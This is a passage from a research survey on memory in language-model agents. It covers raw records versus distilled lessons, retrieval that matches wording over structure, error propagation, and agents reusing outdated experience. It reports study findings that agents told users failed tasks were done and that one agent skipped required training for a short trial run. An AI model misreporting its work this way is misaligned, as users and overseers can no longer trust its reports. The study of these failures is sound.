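| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models got worse after their peak. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below their no-memory baselines, GLM 5.2 finished level with its baseline, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain. The test had only 50 puzzles, and GPT-5.5's drop was six puzzles. The drops are probably somewhat overstated, because each peak is the best of several noisy measurements and so tends to be too high.

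In a separate experiment on ARC-AGI Stream, the model could keep a raw record, delete it or turn it into a lesson. It mostly kept raw records, and these accounted for nearly all the benefit. When the solver read only the lessons, it did no better than without memory. In the repeated runs, when updates came after every puzzle, models that could skip writing lessons did better than models that had to write them (49.0% against 43.2%), but they did worse with batches of 8 (39.8% against 47.8%) or 32 (55.4% against 59.0%).

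### Raw records or distilled lessons

Zhang and colleagues conclude that raw records are the safer default, and their results on other benchmarks mostly support this. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with a log of every past episode. It solved 75.3% with ACE, 69% with Agent Workflow Memory and 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. But on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest with ACE, at 74%, compared with at most 70% with logs.

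These logs were partly processed. For AppWorld, a model had summarised each episode in prose. For ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 had turned each trajectory into a description, a cleaned-up sequence of actions and some strategic guidelines. Unlike the other methods, the logs kept each episode in its own entry, which no later update changed.

Hu and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found distilled insights safer than raw trajectories across task families. *Memory Transfer Learning* also favours insights for coding agents that reuse experience from other kinds of work. The conflict could arise because the experiments differ in whether the agent has records from the same family as its current task, and in whether a model writes each lesson once or keeps rewriting it.

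The number of records each agent read explains much of the difference in results. When the library contained only one family of tasks, raw trajectories also beat insights on the harder family in each of Hu and colleagues' environments, though insights were ahead on the easier families. Raw trajectories lost that lead once the library held easier tasks too, although all the suitable records were still there. The agent received only one record, which could come from the wrong family. Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld agent read every record, so a wrong one could not displace a right one. When they cut its logs to 16, to cover six types of task, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 76.8%, about the same as with ACE.

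Their test of long prompts is consistent with this. GPT-5.4 scored 43.4% with 400 randomly chosen puzzles and their solutions in the prompt, compared with 28.2% when the prompt contained 400 puzzles without solutions. It scored 76.6% with raw records in the main comparison, where the records apparently came from the same family as the test puzzle. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but raw solutions seem to help much more when someone has already sorted them by family.

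*LifeMem* (2026) reports a similar problem with Synapse, a system that retrieves whole trajectories. As its library filled with trajectories from other tasks, Synapse retrieved irrelevant ones and showed severe negative transfer. Grouping trajectories by the structure of their workflows made average backward transfer positive.

The evidence on rewriting is also favourable, but less complete. Hu and colleagues' insights are most like the lessons that GPT-5.4 added without seeing or editing earlier ones. Those lessons did far better than lessons under the usual updates. The table compares the two studies, and its ALFWorld columns show success on cleaning tasks.

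| What the agent reads | ALFWorld, cleaning experience only (Hu and colleagues) | ALFWorld, placing experience as well (Hu and colleagues) | ARC-AGI Stream (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.6% |
| Lessons written once | 65.5% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Lessons edited after every puzzle | Not tested | Not tested | 43.2% |

Percentages from different benchmarks are not comparable, but the ranking within each column is informative. Raw records rank first in the two columns where the agent receives suitable experience, but lose their lead in the column where it may receive other experience instead.

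Zhang and colleagues studied the same two ALFWorld task families as Hu and colleagues, and comparing their results is the closest thing to a direct test of rewriting. Hu and colleagues found that insights written once from placing tasks raised success on cleaning tasks by 6.5 points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-nano consolidated lessons from placing tasks for between 1 and 100 rounds, and the lessons interfered more with cleaning tasks as the number of rounds increased. The number of rewrites is a likely cause of the difference, but the studies also used different models and gave the agent different amounts of text, which could also explain it.

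*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tests a design that avoids rewriting lessons. The agent keeps raw trajectories and their outcomes, infers rules from them for the current task, and discards the rules afterwards. The agent achieved a higher overall success rate on new tasks with fewer model calls on average. Once the agent discards a mistaken rule, that rule can no longer shape later trajectories.

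Even a lesson written only once can be unsafe. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that a lesson from a single episode can help on that episode and harm the agent on others, and that narrowing its scope repairs some of these lessons. Revised lessons can still transfer to new tasks. *Use and Disuse* (2026) tested memory carried from ALFWorld to ScienceWorld, and from answering questions to checking claims. ACE, which revises its lessons repeatedly, was one of only two methods that gained from the earlier experience in both cases.

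An agent can also keep both formats. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), a system called WikiTrace links each insight to the trajectories behind it, so the agent can look up what happened. Across five benchmarks, it did better than the same insights without links and caused fewer failures on tasks the agent could solve without memory. A linked insight can still be wrong, because the model may have misdiagnosed the original failure. WikiTrace also puts every insight into the prompt, so a large library would still need a way to select the relevant ones.

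## Retrieval that matches wording rather than structure

When a library is too large for the model's context, a search function compares texts to choose which records the agent reads. BM25, which Hu and colleagues used, scores two texts by the words they share. Many other systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

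### How the search chooses

When an agent stores a record, the program computes an embedding of the record's key and saves it with the record. When a new task arrives, the program computes an embedding of the query, which is usually the task description. It then scores every record by the cosine similarity between the query's embedding $q$ and the key's embedding $k$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

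The score is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, and it falls as the lists diverge. The program then sorts the records by score and copies the top few into the model's context.

The score depends only on the two texts, so it doesn't reflect whether a record has helped on earlier tasks. A toy embedding, with a 1 for each word that occurs in a text and a 0 for each word that doesn't, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the new task is "put a clean bowl on the fridge" and the library holds two records.

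| Task in the stored record | Words shared with the new task | Cosine similarity | Steps suit the new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put a bowl on the fridge" | 6 | 0.93 | No, the washing is missing |
| "Put a clean cup in the cabinet" | 4 | 0.57 | Yes |

An agent that receives only the top record never sees the one with the right steps. Real embeddings capture more than shared words, but they can fail in the same way. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) reports a test in which statements about a heat engine clustered by shared wording, not by whether they were correct.

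A search can also return an unsuitable record because it shares the task's topic. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, ran agents through streams of office and AI-research tasks, with feedback once per task. In a case they call "Same Project, Wrong Operation", the agent had to audit the statistics in a software-engineering paper, including survey counts, a measure of agreement between raters and several derived percentages. The search returned a successful record about the same paper and code repository. But in that record the agent had compared the paper's data-processing pipeline with the code, a task that required none of these calculations.

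The agent reported the agreement figures correctly and noticed that some input files were missing. But it did not redo the arithmetic behind the approval rates, check the rounding of another percentage or inspect how the script converted labels. It scored 0.333 out of 1. Tan and colleagues conclude that a reusable record has to include the operation and its checks as well as the project.

They also warn that one case can't show how often this happens. They don't report a run of this task without the record, so the agent might have skipped the calculations anyway. On average, retrieving past cases raised a small model's score on new research tasks from 21.3 to 24.9 out of 100, but its score on alignment tasks, such as comparing a paper with its code, fell from 28.0 to 23.9.

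### How often the search prefers the wrong match

In household tasks, the same steps work for many objects, so these tasks can show whether retrieval matches wording or structure. Kohar and Krishnan (2025) found in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* that embeddings confuse cleaning, heating and cooling tasks when the objects are new, and largely ignore the order of the actions.

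Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, repeated the test with newer embedding models and more reliable labels. They searched 336 ALFWorld trajectories for 118 tasks and checked whether the top result had the same task type, such as heating an object and then placing it. Two stricter checks also required a different object, or both a different object and a different destination. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the top result passed each check.

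| Requirement for the top result | Random choice | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | gemini-embedding-001 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task type | 16.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 50.0 |
| Same type, different object | 15.3 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| Same type, different object and destination | 14.1 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

The bottom row shows how strongly familiar nouns influence the search, but it doesn't mean that an agent would do better with random records, because a trajectory with the right steps and the same object counts as a miss there even though it would help the agent. The top row is closer to what an agent experiences, and in it the two larger models chose the wrong task type about a quarter of the time. The risk is greater when the library has no record with both the right object and the right steps. These results suggest that the search will then often return a record with the right object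 but the wrong steps.

In a more extreme example from mathematics, the top result for one problem was an almost identical text with one inequality reversed, which scored 0.860 for similarity. An equivalent problem with renamed variables scored 0.821 and came fourth. The benchmark deliberately includes such decoys, so its failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary libraries. With light rewording, the search ranked the right problem first for at most 12.2% of queries, but it still usually placed it in the top ten (for at least 95.2%).

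In reranking, a model reads the top ten retrieved results and chooses among them. Rashid and Kellis measured how much this narrowed the gap between how often the right result was in the top ten and how often it was ranked first. Three models closed between 43% and 76% of the gap on household tasks, and between 5% and 63% on mathematics.

Developers can also change the text that the search compares. Kohar and Krishnan had GPT-5 summarise each procedure without naming the objects, and these summaries matched tasks with new objects more reliably. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the key includes the start of the first observation, which separates tasks that share a template but start from different situations. (People are drawn to surface features too. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) cites experiments in which surface similarity affected which analogies people recalled,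 even though they preferred analogies based on shared relations.)

Similarity search can also cause under-generalisation by missing a useful record that shares few words with the request. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a recipe, the search may not retrieve the allergy. *Jetriever* (2026) reports a test with 125 indirect requests, in which GPT-5-mini scored 84.0% with the relevant memory already in its context but at most 16.0% when a memory system had to find it.

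### Lessons from other kinds of coding

Similarity search can still be useful when the library holds nothing from the same kind of task. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Transfer Learning* on six coding benchmarks, using a library for each that held only records from the others. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench (competition problems), Aider Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages), SWE-bench Verified (changes to real code repositories), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), ReplicationBench (replication of astrophysics papers) and MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research).

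GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the records in four formats:

- **Trajectory:** the commands and their output, without the agent's reasoning.
- **Workflow:** a goal and the commands that served it.
- **Summary:** an account of the task and of why the attempt succeeded or failed.
- **Insight:** general advice that leaves out specific files and details.

Before the agent began, the search returned the three records with the highest cosine similarity. For trajectories, it compared the new task description with the stored ones. For the other formats, the model wrote a plan of four or five sentences, which the search used as the query.

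The scores below are shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The average covers all six benchmarks.

| Memory | Average | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | ReplicationBench | MLGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.730 | 0.315 | 0.111 | 0.667 |
| Trajectories | 0.534 | 0.770 | 0.270 | 0.122 | 0.583 |
| Workflows | 0.538 | 0.770 | 0.348 | 0.111 | 0.583 |
| Summaries | 0.546 | 0.760 | 0.371 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
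| Insights | 0.560 | 0.770 | 0.360 | 0.189 | 0.750 |

Insights raised the average by 3.7 percentage points, a gain of 18 tasks out of the 491 implied by the scores. Average success on a single attempt rose by only 1.9 points. Insights also improved the results of two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 by 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder by 1.8.

The losses with concrete formats are small in absolute terms. Trajectories lowered the number of solved Terminal-Bench 2 tasks from 28 to 24 out of 89. MLGym-Bench appears to have 12 tasks, so its drop from 0.667 to 0.583 amounts to one task. The steady rise in the average from trajectories to insights is better evidence than any one of these losses.

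Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify how insights had helped the agent on tasks it failed without memory. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from a specific algorithm or data structure. Most came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing each change. In one case, the agent was given an insight from a competition problem about writing a few quick tests, and it then solved a SWE-bench task that it had failed without memory.

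Such advice is correct on almost every coding task, so a search can return it for a structurally different task without causing over-generalisation. This may also explain why agents scored higher with task-agnostic insights than with task-specific ones, averaging 0.534 against 0.523 on three benchmarks. Kim and colleagues had a model guess the original task from each insight, then called the 30% with the most accurate guesses task-specific and the 30% with the least accurate task-agnostic.

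The difference was in the same direction on all three benchmarks, but it was tiny, at about nine more successes in 870 if each task had three attempts. The test also measures how hard it is to tell which task an insight came from, not whether its condition is right. The advice to use a heat source to change the state of a substance is hard to trace to its original task, but it still fails for freezing.

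### Three kinds of negative transfer

With memory, the agent failed some tasks that it solved without it. Kim and colleagues sort these failures into three kinds. They publish the examples below without saying which kind each one is, but each fits one reasonably well.

*Domain-mismatched anchoring* occurs when an agent builds on the assumptions of a record that looks similar to its task but is structurally irrelevant. One agent retrieved a trajectory about predicting house prices and used it as a reference for its first steps on a task from another benchmark. The trajectory included a function call with an option that the installed library rejects. The agent followed it and got an error, although the stored record contained the error message.

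*False validation confidence* occurs when a lesson about checking work leads an agent to trust a superficial check. In one case, an agent had to improve a maze-navigation program and produce five trained models. It retrieved advice to verify that the data and model files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. The agent took this as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training, and failed.

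*Misapplied best-practice transfer* occurs when an agent applies a previously successful routine to a new task whose requirements conflict with it. For a C++ exercise, an agent retrieved a workflow for creating a single source file in R. Following it, the agent overwrote the existing C++ files without checking their structure, and failed.

Better retrieval could have prevented the C++ failure, since the record came from the wrong language. In the maze example, the advice was sound and the agent distorted it, so better retrieval might not have helped. Kim and colleagues don't report how common each kind of failure is. Some of the failures may also be due to chance, because even an agent without memory may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

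### Why smarter selection did not help

Kim and colleagues found that having a model select or rewrite retrieved insights worked better than having no memory, but worse than plain embedding similarity. In one test, the model picked the three most helpful of 20 retrieved insights. In a separate test, it rewrote the retrieved insights to suit the new task.

| Method | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | ReplicationBench | Average |
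|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.111 | 0.584 |
| Reranking by a model | 0.920 | 0.730 | 0.144 | 0.598 |
| Rewriting for the task | 0.920 | 0.760 | 0.144 | 0.608 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.930 | 0.770 | 0.189 | 0.630 |

Out of 290 tasks, reranking solved nine fewer than plain similarity, and rewriting solved six fewer. Differences this small could be chance, so the test shows no benefit from either remedy and only weak evidence of harm.

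Kim and colleagues suggest that it is hard to know at the start of a long task what knowledge the agent will need. A model that reads only the task description can't foresee, for example, that a software package will be missing. It may therefore pick insights that match the topic and pass over the general habits that help most. The plain search also had some help, because its query was a plan written by a model.

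The library's contents also matter. In the household tests by Rashid and Kellis, the library held trajectories with the right steps, so a reranker could move one to the top. The coding library held nothing from the tested benchmark, so there was often no closely matching procedure to find. *REM* (2026) and *Hippo* (2026), two coding and web agents, do use a model to choose among embedding results. *Hippo* reports a selection rate of 75.2% on web-browsing queries for which a matching experience was available.

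Retrieving the right record has no effect if the model doesn't need it. Rashid and Kellis gave a solver either the right solved mathematics problem or a misleading one, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The solver was already right on 97% to 100% of the answers it finished, so retrieval had almost nothing to improve.

Search quality matters more when the answer depends on a particular record. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on factual questions with and without a stored web page. Pages that contained the answer helped much more than comparable pages that didn't, but ordinary retrieval placed only 40% of the answer-containing pages in its top ten. On two coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the stored records had no measurable effect, even when they were left unprocessed.

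*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) reports a similar result for questions about long conversations. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the retrieval method, but changed by only 3 to 8 points with how the memories were written. These studies are compatible with the coding result, because a missing fact makes a question unanswerable, whereas an agent that misses one piece of general coding advice can often use another or do without.

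Household procedures are closer to facts in this respect, since an agent that needs the washing step gains little from general advice about searching rooms. Retrieving the wrong procedure can also be worse than getting no help. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal.

### Separate insights and repeated searches

The size of the units stored in the library also affects what the agent reads, because a search can return only those units. Hu and colleagues compared retrieving bundles of insights from a single episode with retrieving insights separately, possibly from different episodes. They also tested separate insights with a new search every four steps.

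The table gives success rates in per cent. It leaves out the placing tasks, which the agent almost always solved without memory.

| Tested tasks and stored experience | No memory | Bundles | Separate insights | Separate, repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld cleaning, with cleaning only | 54 | 65.5 | 55.0 | 79.5 |
| ALFWorld cleaning, with placing first | 54 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 78.0 |
| BabyAI finding, with finding only | 49 | 46.0 | 32.0 | 48.0 |
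| BabyAI finding, with mixed first | 49 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 45.5 |
| BabyAI mixed, with mixed only | 70 | 65.5 | 75.5 | 70.0 |
| BabyAI mixed, with finding first | 70 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| BabyAI mixed, with finding added later | 70 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 73.0 |

Separate storage helped most when the agent had learned only from the mixed BabyAI tasks. These tasks mix three kinds of instruction, so their insights cover different situations and have distinct keys. The agent solved 75.5% of the mixed tasks when insights were stored separately and 65.5% when they were bundled.

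The finding tasks all have nearly the same instruction, and their insights are mostly variations on how to search a row of rooms. Near-identical queries produce near-identical scores, so retrieval keeps returning the same entries, which Hu and colleagues call retrieval diversity collapse. The 240 retrieved items included only 13 different insights, and 88.5% of queries had the same top result. Elsewhere the paper gives 82 of 200 queries for the most common top result, so the exact share is uncertain. The agent solved 32% of the tasks, 17 percentage points less than without memory.

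On the mixed tasks, 81% of queries also had the same top result, yet the separate insights beat both bundles and no memory. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the drop. The content of the dominant insight must matter too, because any errors in it spread widely if it is retrieved for almost every task.

With separate insights, experience with the mixed tasks raised success on the finding tasks from 32% to 47%. This 15-point gain is the largest forward transfer in the study, but the agent still did slightly worse than without memory and clearly worse than with bundles. Most of the gain therefore made up for damage from the repetitive library.

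Repetitive entries can also crowd out older ones. After the agent added insights from 200 finding tasks, its success rate on the mixed tasks fell from 75.5% to 65.5%. The library still contained the earlier insights, but the new ones often outranked them. With bundles, the success rate did not fall in the same test, though it had started at 65.5%.

On ALFWorld, splitting the bundles hurt performance for another reason, according to Hu and colleagues. A cleaning task requires finding, taking, washing and placing an object in sequence, and separate insights may cover only some of these steps. Searching again during the task largely solved this problem, raising success from 55.0% to 79.5% with cleaning experience alone. With placing experience as well, success was 78.0%, compared with 72.0% for bundles and 71.0% for raw trajectories.

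In one episode, the agent had to clean an egg and put it on a side table. It retrieved advice that the cleaning command works only at the sink, so the agent should take an object there first. It followed this advice and completed the task. A search based on the whole task may match "egg" and "side table", while a later search can match the agent's current step.

On the BabyAI finding tasks, the benefit of repeated search depended on the library. With finding experience only, repeated search raised success from 32% to 48%, about the level reached without memory. With mixed experience first, it brought no gain (45.5% against 47.0%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the agent needs the same kind of advice throughout these tasks, so a new search adds little. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra searches, because the agents also built up different libraries during training. Still,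 the ALFWorld result fits Kim and colleagues' explanation of why reranking failed. They also suggest retrieving memories step by step, but did not test this on their coding tasks.

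## Why agents follow retrieved experience without checking it

A wrongly retrieved record does harm only if the agent acts on it, so the damage depends on how closely agents follow retrieved records and whether they detect when one doesn't fit.

### Similar tasks, similar answers

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this on three agents. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Before each task, the agent receives one to four past attempts as examples.

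The researchers gave each task two scores. Input similarity compares the new task with the retrieved one, and output similarity compares the agent's new answer with the retrieved answer. For hospital records, input similarity is the cosine similarity between the questions, and output similarity comes from a program that detects plagiarised code. For driving, the output score is

$$e^{-\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert^2}$$

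where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two paths. It is 1 when the paths are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

Xiong and colleagues found that when an agent's new input resembled the input in a retrieved record, its output usually resembled the record's output too. They call this tendency experience-following. The correlation doesn't prove that the agent copies the record. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its records would also show some correlation.

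A second experiment shows more convincingly that errors in the records had been affecting the agent's driving. When the researchers replaced the stored paths with correct ones, the agent retrieved the same past tasks as before, but its performance improved immediately.

### How errors spread through a library

An agent that stores its own answers can save a copied error as a new record and later copy it again. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. They compared several rules for deciding which attempts enter the library, using agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Ida (2026) lists the published success rates, in per cent, in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a slide deck about their paper.

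| What the agent adds to a library of correct records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8 | 40.1 | 71.5 |
| Every attempt | 13.1 | 32.3 | 59.9 |
| Attempts that GPT-4o-mini accepts | 26.2 | 36.9 | 74.0 |
| Attempts that a specially trained GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 34.7 | 47.4 | 79.5 |
| Attempts that agree with the known answer | 38.5 | 51.0 | 85.4 |

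All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. The best storage rule requires the correct answers, which a deployed agent rarely has, but training the judge on 300 labelled attempts achieved much of the same gain.

A simple model shows how a library can deteriorate even if it starts without errors. Suppose the agent copies its retrieved record with probability $f$ and otherwise solves the task itself, with error rate $e$. Copying a wrong record always gives a wrong answer. Copying a correct record gives a wrong answer with probability $m$, because the new task needs something different. If $x_t$ is the share of wrong records and the agent's new answers form the next generation of records, then

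$$x_{t+1} = f\,[x_t + (1-x_t)\,m] + (1-f)\,e$$

With $f = 0.8$, $m = 0.1$ and $e = 0.3$, the first generation of answers is 14% wrong, the second 24% and the third 31%, which is already worse than the 30% of an agent without memory. The error rate eventually settles at 50%. If correct records always suited the new task ($m = 0$), it would never rise above 30%. So in this model, the library becomes worse than no library only because some correct records don't suit the new task. A filter that kept out every wrong answer would hold the error rate at 14%.

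Filtering at storage can't remove records that are correct but unsuitable for later tasks. Xiong and colleagues therefore also deleted records that the agent had used at least five times with poor results on average. When the judge knew the correct answers, deletion raised success from 38.7% to 42.1% on hospital records and from 85.4% to 89.6% on network attacks, with a smaller gain in driving. It slightly lowered success for a fourth, synthetic agent that predicts the values of a hidden linear function. With a weak LLM as the judge, deletion made results worse in driving and on network attacks.

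The deleted records matched later tasks about as well as the others, but the agent's answers resembled them less. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay and suggest that such records give so little guidance that the agent has to rely on its own reasoning. The agent evidently doesn't copy every record that looks similar, so experience-following has a limit.

### When the tool changes

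A test of whether agents check a record before reusing it needs a record that was certainly correct and a change that certainly makes it wrong. For *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants is called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. Priority 1 is the highest priority in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other.

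The services accept an outdated request without an error message. If an agent writes "attendees" after the field has been renamed "guests", the calendar stores an event with no participants and returns the same confirmation as for a correct request. The agent can discover the mistake with a read tool, which shows the stored event.

Just before the final task, some agents completed a similar task on the same version ("valid experience"), some completed one on the other version ("out-of-date experience"), and some had no earlier task ("no experience"). Xu and colleagues ran every change in both directions with six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The table shows success rates in per cent.

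| What the agent could consult | No experience | Valid | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation that gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Documentation that explains the number | 88 | 100 | 42 |
| Documentation that lists the fields or values | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| A tool definition, already in the context, that lists them | 100 | 100 | 49 |

The top row shows that experience can help or mislead agents. Without experience, the agents guessed the convention. They always got the month right when January was 1, as is usual, but only 40% of the time when it was 0. Agents with experience of an earlier task didn't have to guess, because the user had explained the convention in that request. After the convention changed, they used the old one in every first attempt.

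This is not clear evidence of carelessness, however. When the documentation is incomplete, nothing in the agent's context reveals the change, so it is reasonable to rely on what worked last time until the result shows otherwise. The failures in the bottom row are harder to excuse, because the agent could read the current field names in the tool definition and still failed about half the time. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

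### How experience replaces checking

Agents without experience searched the documentation before their first change in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where it explained a number. Agents with experience searched in at most 6% of runs, even when the experience was valid, so they had stopped looking before anything went wrong. They mentioned the earlier task in their written reasoning about equally often whether the experience was valid (24% of runs) or out of date (25%).

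In 135 of 144 earlier tasks with a renamed field or changed structure, the agents never opened the old documentation. They still repeated the old field in 61% of those runs, so they were not simply trusting documentation they had read. A single successful call was enough for them to reuse the field.

Reading back the stored result let agents recover from an outdated request. When the tool definition listed the current fields or the documentation explained the number, 94 of the 97 runs that began with an outdated request and read back the result succeeded, compared with 1 of the 184 that began the same way but did not read it back. Under these conditions, Qwen3.8-Flash read back every write and always succeeded, while MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded in 5% of runs. These models therefore share a tendency to follow old records, but only some of them fail to correct the mistake.

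The agents' own reports don't reveal the problem. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent telling the user that the task was done. A library that relied on such reports would store these failures as successes.

More practice made matters worse. Success with out-of-date experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. With valid experience it stayed between 97% and 100%. (Xu and colleagues compare this with the Einstellung effect, in which people who have solved problems one way keep using that method when a simpler one is available. They don't claim that the mechanism is the same.)

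In these tests, the earlier task was in the same conversation. An experience library instead supplies selected text in a new session. Xu and colleagues also tested stored notes and scripts, using final tasks that depended on information from the earlier task, such as who belongs to "my review panel". Success rates are again in per cent.

| Where the agent keeps its experience | No experience | Valid | Out of date |
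|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | 7 | 100 | 47 |
| A note that it wrote, shown in full | 7 | 99 | 72 |
| The three best-matching entries from the note | 10 | 96 | 76 |
| A reusable script and a note | 3 | 91 | 61 |

Retrieved entries most closely resemble an experience library. Agents given out-of-date entries did 20 percentage points worse than agents given valid ones, but far better than agents given nothing, because the entries still identified the right people. The agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the conversation. The researchers did not test why.

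### Which remedies work

Xu and colleagues then tried to make agents more careful when the conversation contained out-of-date experience. In this table, complete documentation gives the right answer, unlike incomplete documentation. "Model calls" is the number of times the program ran the model per task with complete documentation.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
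|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | Not tested | 3.9 |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation | 29% | Not tested | 4.0 |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself beside the request | 99% | Not tested | 2.9 |
| Service returns the stored object after each write | 79% | Not tested | 4.6 |
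| Instruction to read back and correct the result | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |

Few agents opened the documentation that the update notice mentioned. The standing instruction at the start of the conversation did harm. Agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones, probably because they thought they had already done the reading. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote that it could search again but already knew the format.

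When the same instruction was placed beside the request, every agent searched. Searching solved the problem when the documentation contained the answer but otherwise helped very little. The instruction also raised the number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 when the experience was still valid.

Reading back the result worked in both settings. The agent may still repeat the old request, but it can then see the consequence and try again. This took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 for agents with valid experience. Reading back only helps if the agent acts on what it sees. When the service returned the stored object automatically, 77 runs still failed, and in 59 of them the agent saw the wrong result and made no further change.

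Agents can learn from a retrieved record to check their work. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task by hand and included a step that read back the result, 84% of runs copied that step, and success with out-of-date experience reached 88%. When the agents had done the earlier task themselves, only 30% of runs read back the result. This supports what Tan and colleagues concluded, that a reusable record should include its checks. It also means that experiments with hand-written records can underestimate how often agents go wrong when they use their own records.

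### From changed tools to different problems

The failures in *Experience Rot* come from change over time, which makes advice that was right for a task wrong for that same task. When new tasks differ in structure instead, the advice is still right for the old ones. For example, a placing task and a cleaning task can exist in the same kitchen at the same time, so a date or version number can't distinguish them.

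Agents probably also fail to check experience when they apply it to new problems, because they stopped checking while the experience was still valid. The remedies transfer less well. The text of a new problem usually states the relevant limits, such as the maximum volume in a packing problem, but having that text may not be enough. Agents with out-of-date experience failed about half the time even though they had the tool definition that listed "guests". An instruction to reread the problem might help, though Xu and colleagues did not test it on new problems.

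Checking a result catches an error only if the error is visible in what the agent checks. An agent that checks its packing against the original text can see that a volume of 7 exceeds the limit of 5, but if it left volume out of its own formulation and checks only against that, the wrong answer passes. The effect sizes don't transfer to other settings, because each service differed in only one detail and every out-of-date request was wrong by design. Another remedy is to check an insight's stated preconditions before the agent acts.

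Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrapBench*, tested something closer to a new problem structure. In one set of puzzles, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. The stored conversation solves earlier puzzles with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but the new puzzle also needs a factorial. For 0, 2, 2 and 8, a solution is

$$8 \times ((2+2)-0!) = 24$$

because $0! = 1$. Without memory, the model found it. With memory, it kept to the four familiar operations and answered $8 \times (2+2) - 0$, which is 32. The usual version of this game allows only those four operations, so the examples might reasonably suggest that factorials are against the rules. That could justify answering that there is no solution, but not giving a false equation.

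The benchmark has 1,050 such cases. An LLM judge scores each answer for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. In the 350 cases where a previously successful strategy doesn't suit the new problem, Gemini-3-Flash scored 71.0% without memory and 44.4% with the full conversation. With four memory systems that compress or select from the conversation, it scored between 46.7% and 65.5%. Across all the cases, every memory method lowered the score of both models tested. But Wang and colleagues designed the cases to be solvable without memory and to mislead models that use it, so the losses can't show whether memory is harmful on ordinary tasks.

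Control experiments show that the content of the conversation matters more than its length. On a subset where the user moves to a new task, the average score was 92.3% without memory, 94.4% with a harmless conversation and 31.1% with one that established a misleading rule. Just a quarter of the misleading conversation lowered the score to 36.0%.

In another case, a user abuses the model for recommending epinephrine to a child with a rare condition that makes the drug dangerous. The model later withholds it from a different, healthy child who needs it. When the researchers removed the abuse but kept the medical facts, correctness on cases of this kind rose from 66.4% to 91.1%. The limit "for this patient only" was present in both versions, so a model can store a limit accurately and still not follow it.

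Wang and colleagues also wrote a prompt, AdaptiveMem, to warn the model about misleading memories. It raised scores by 11 to 15 points with Gemini but by only 2.5 to 4.2 with a smaller Qwen model, and did not lower scores on an ordinary memory benchmark. The prompt describes the same four risks that the test cases contain, so it may help less with other kinds of mistakes.

### Following bad advice over many steps

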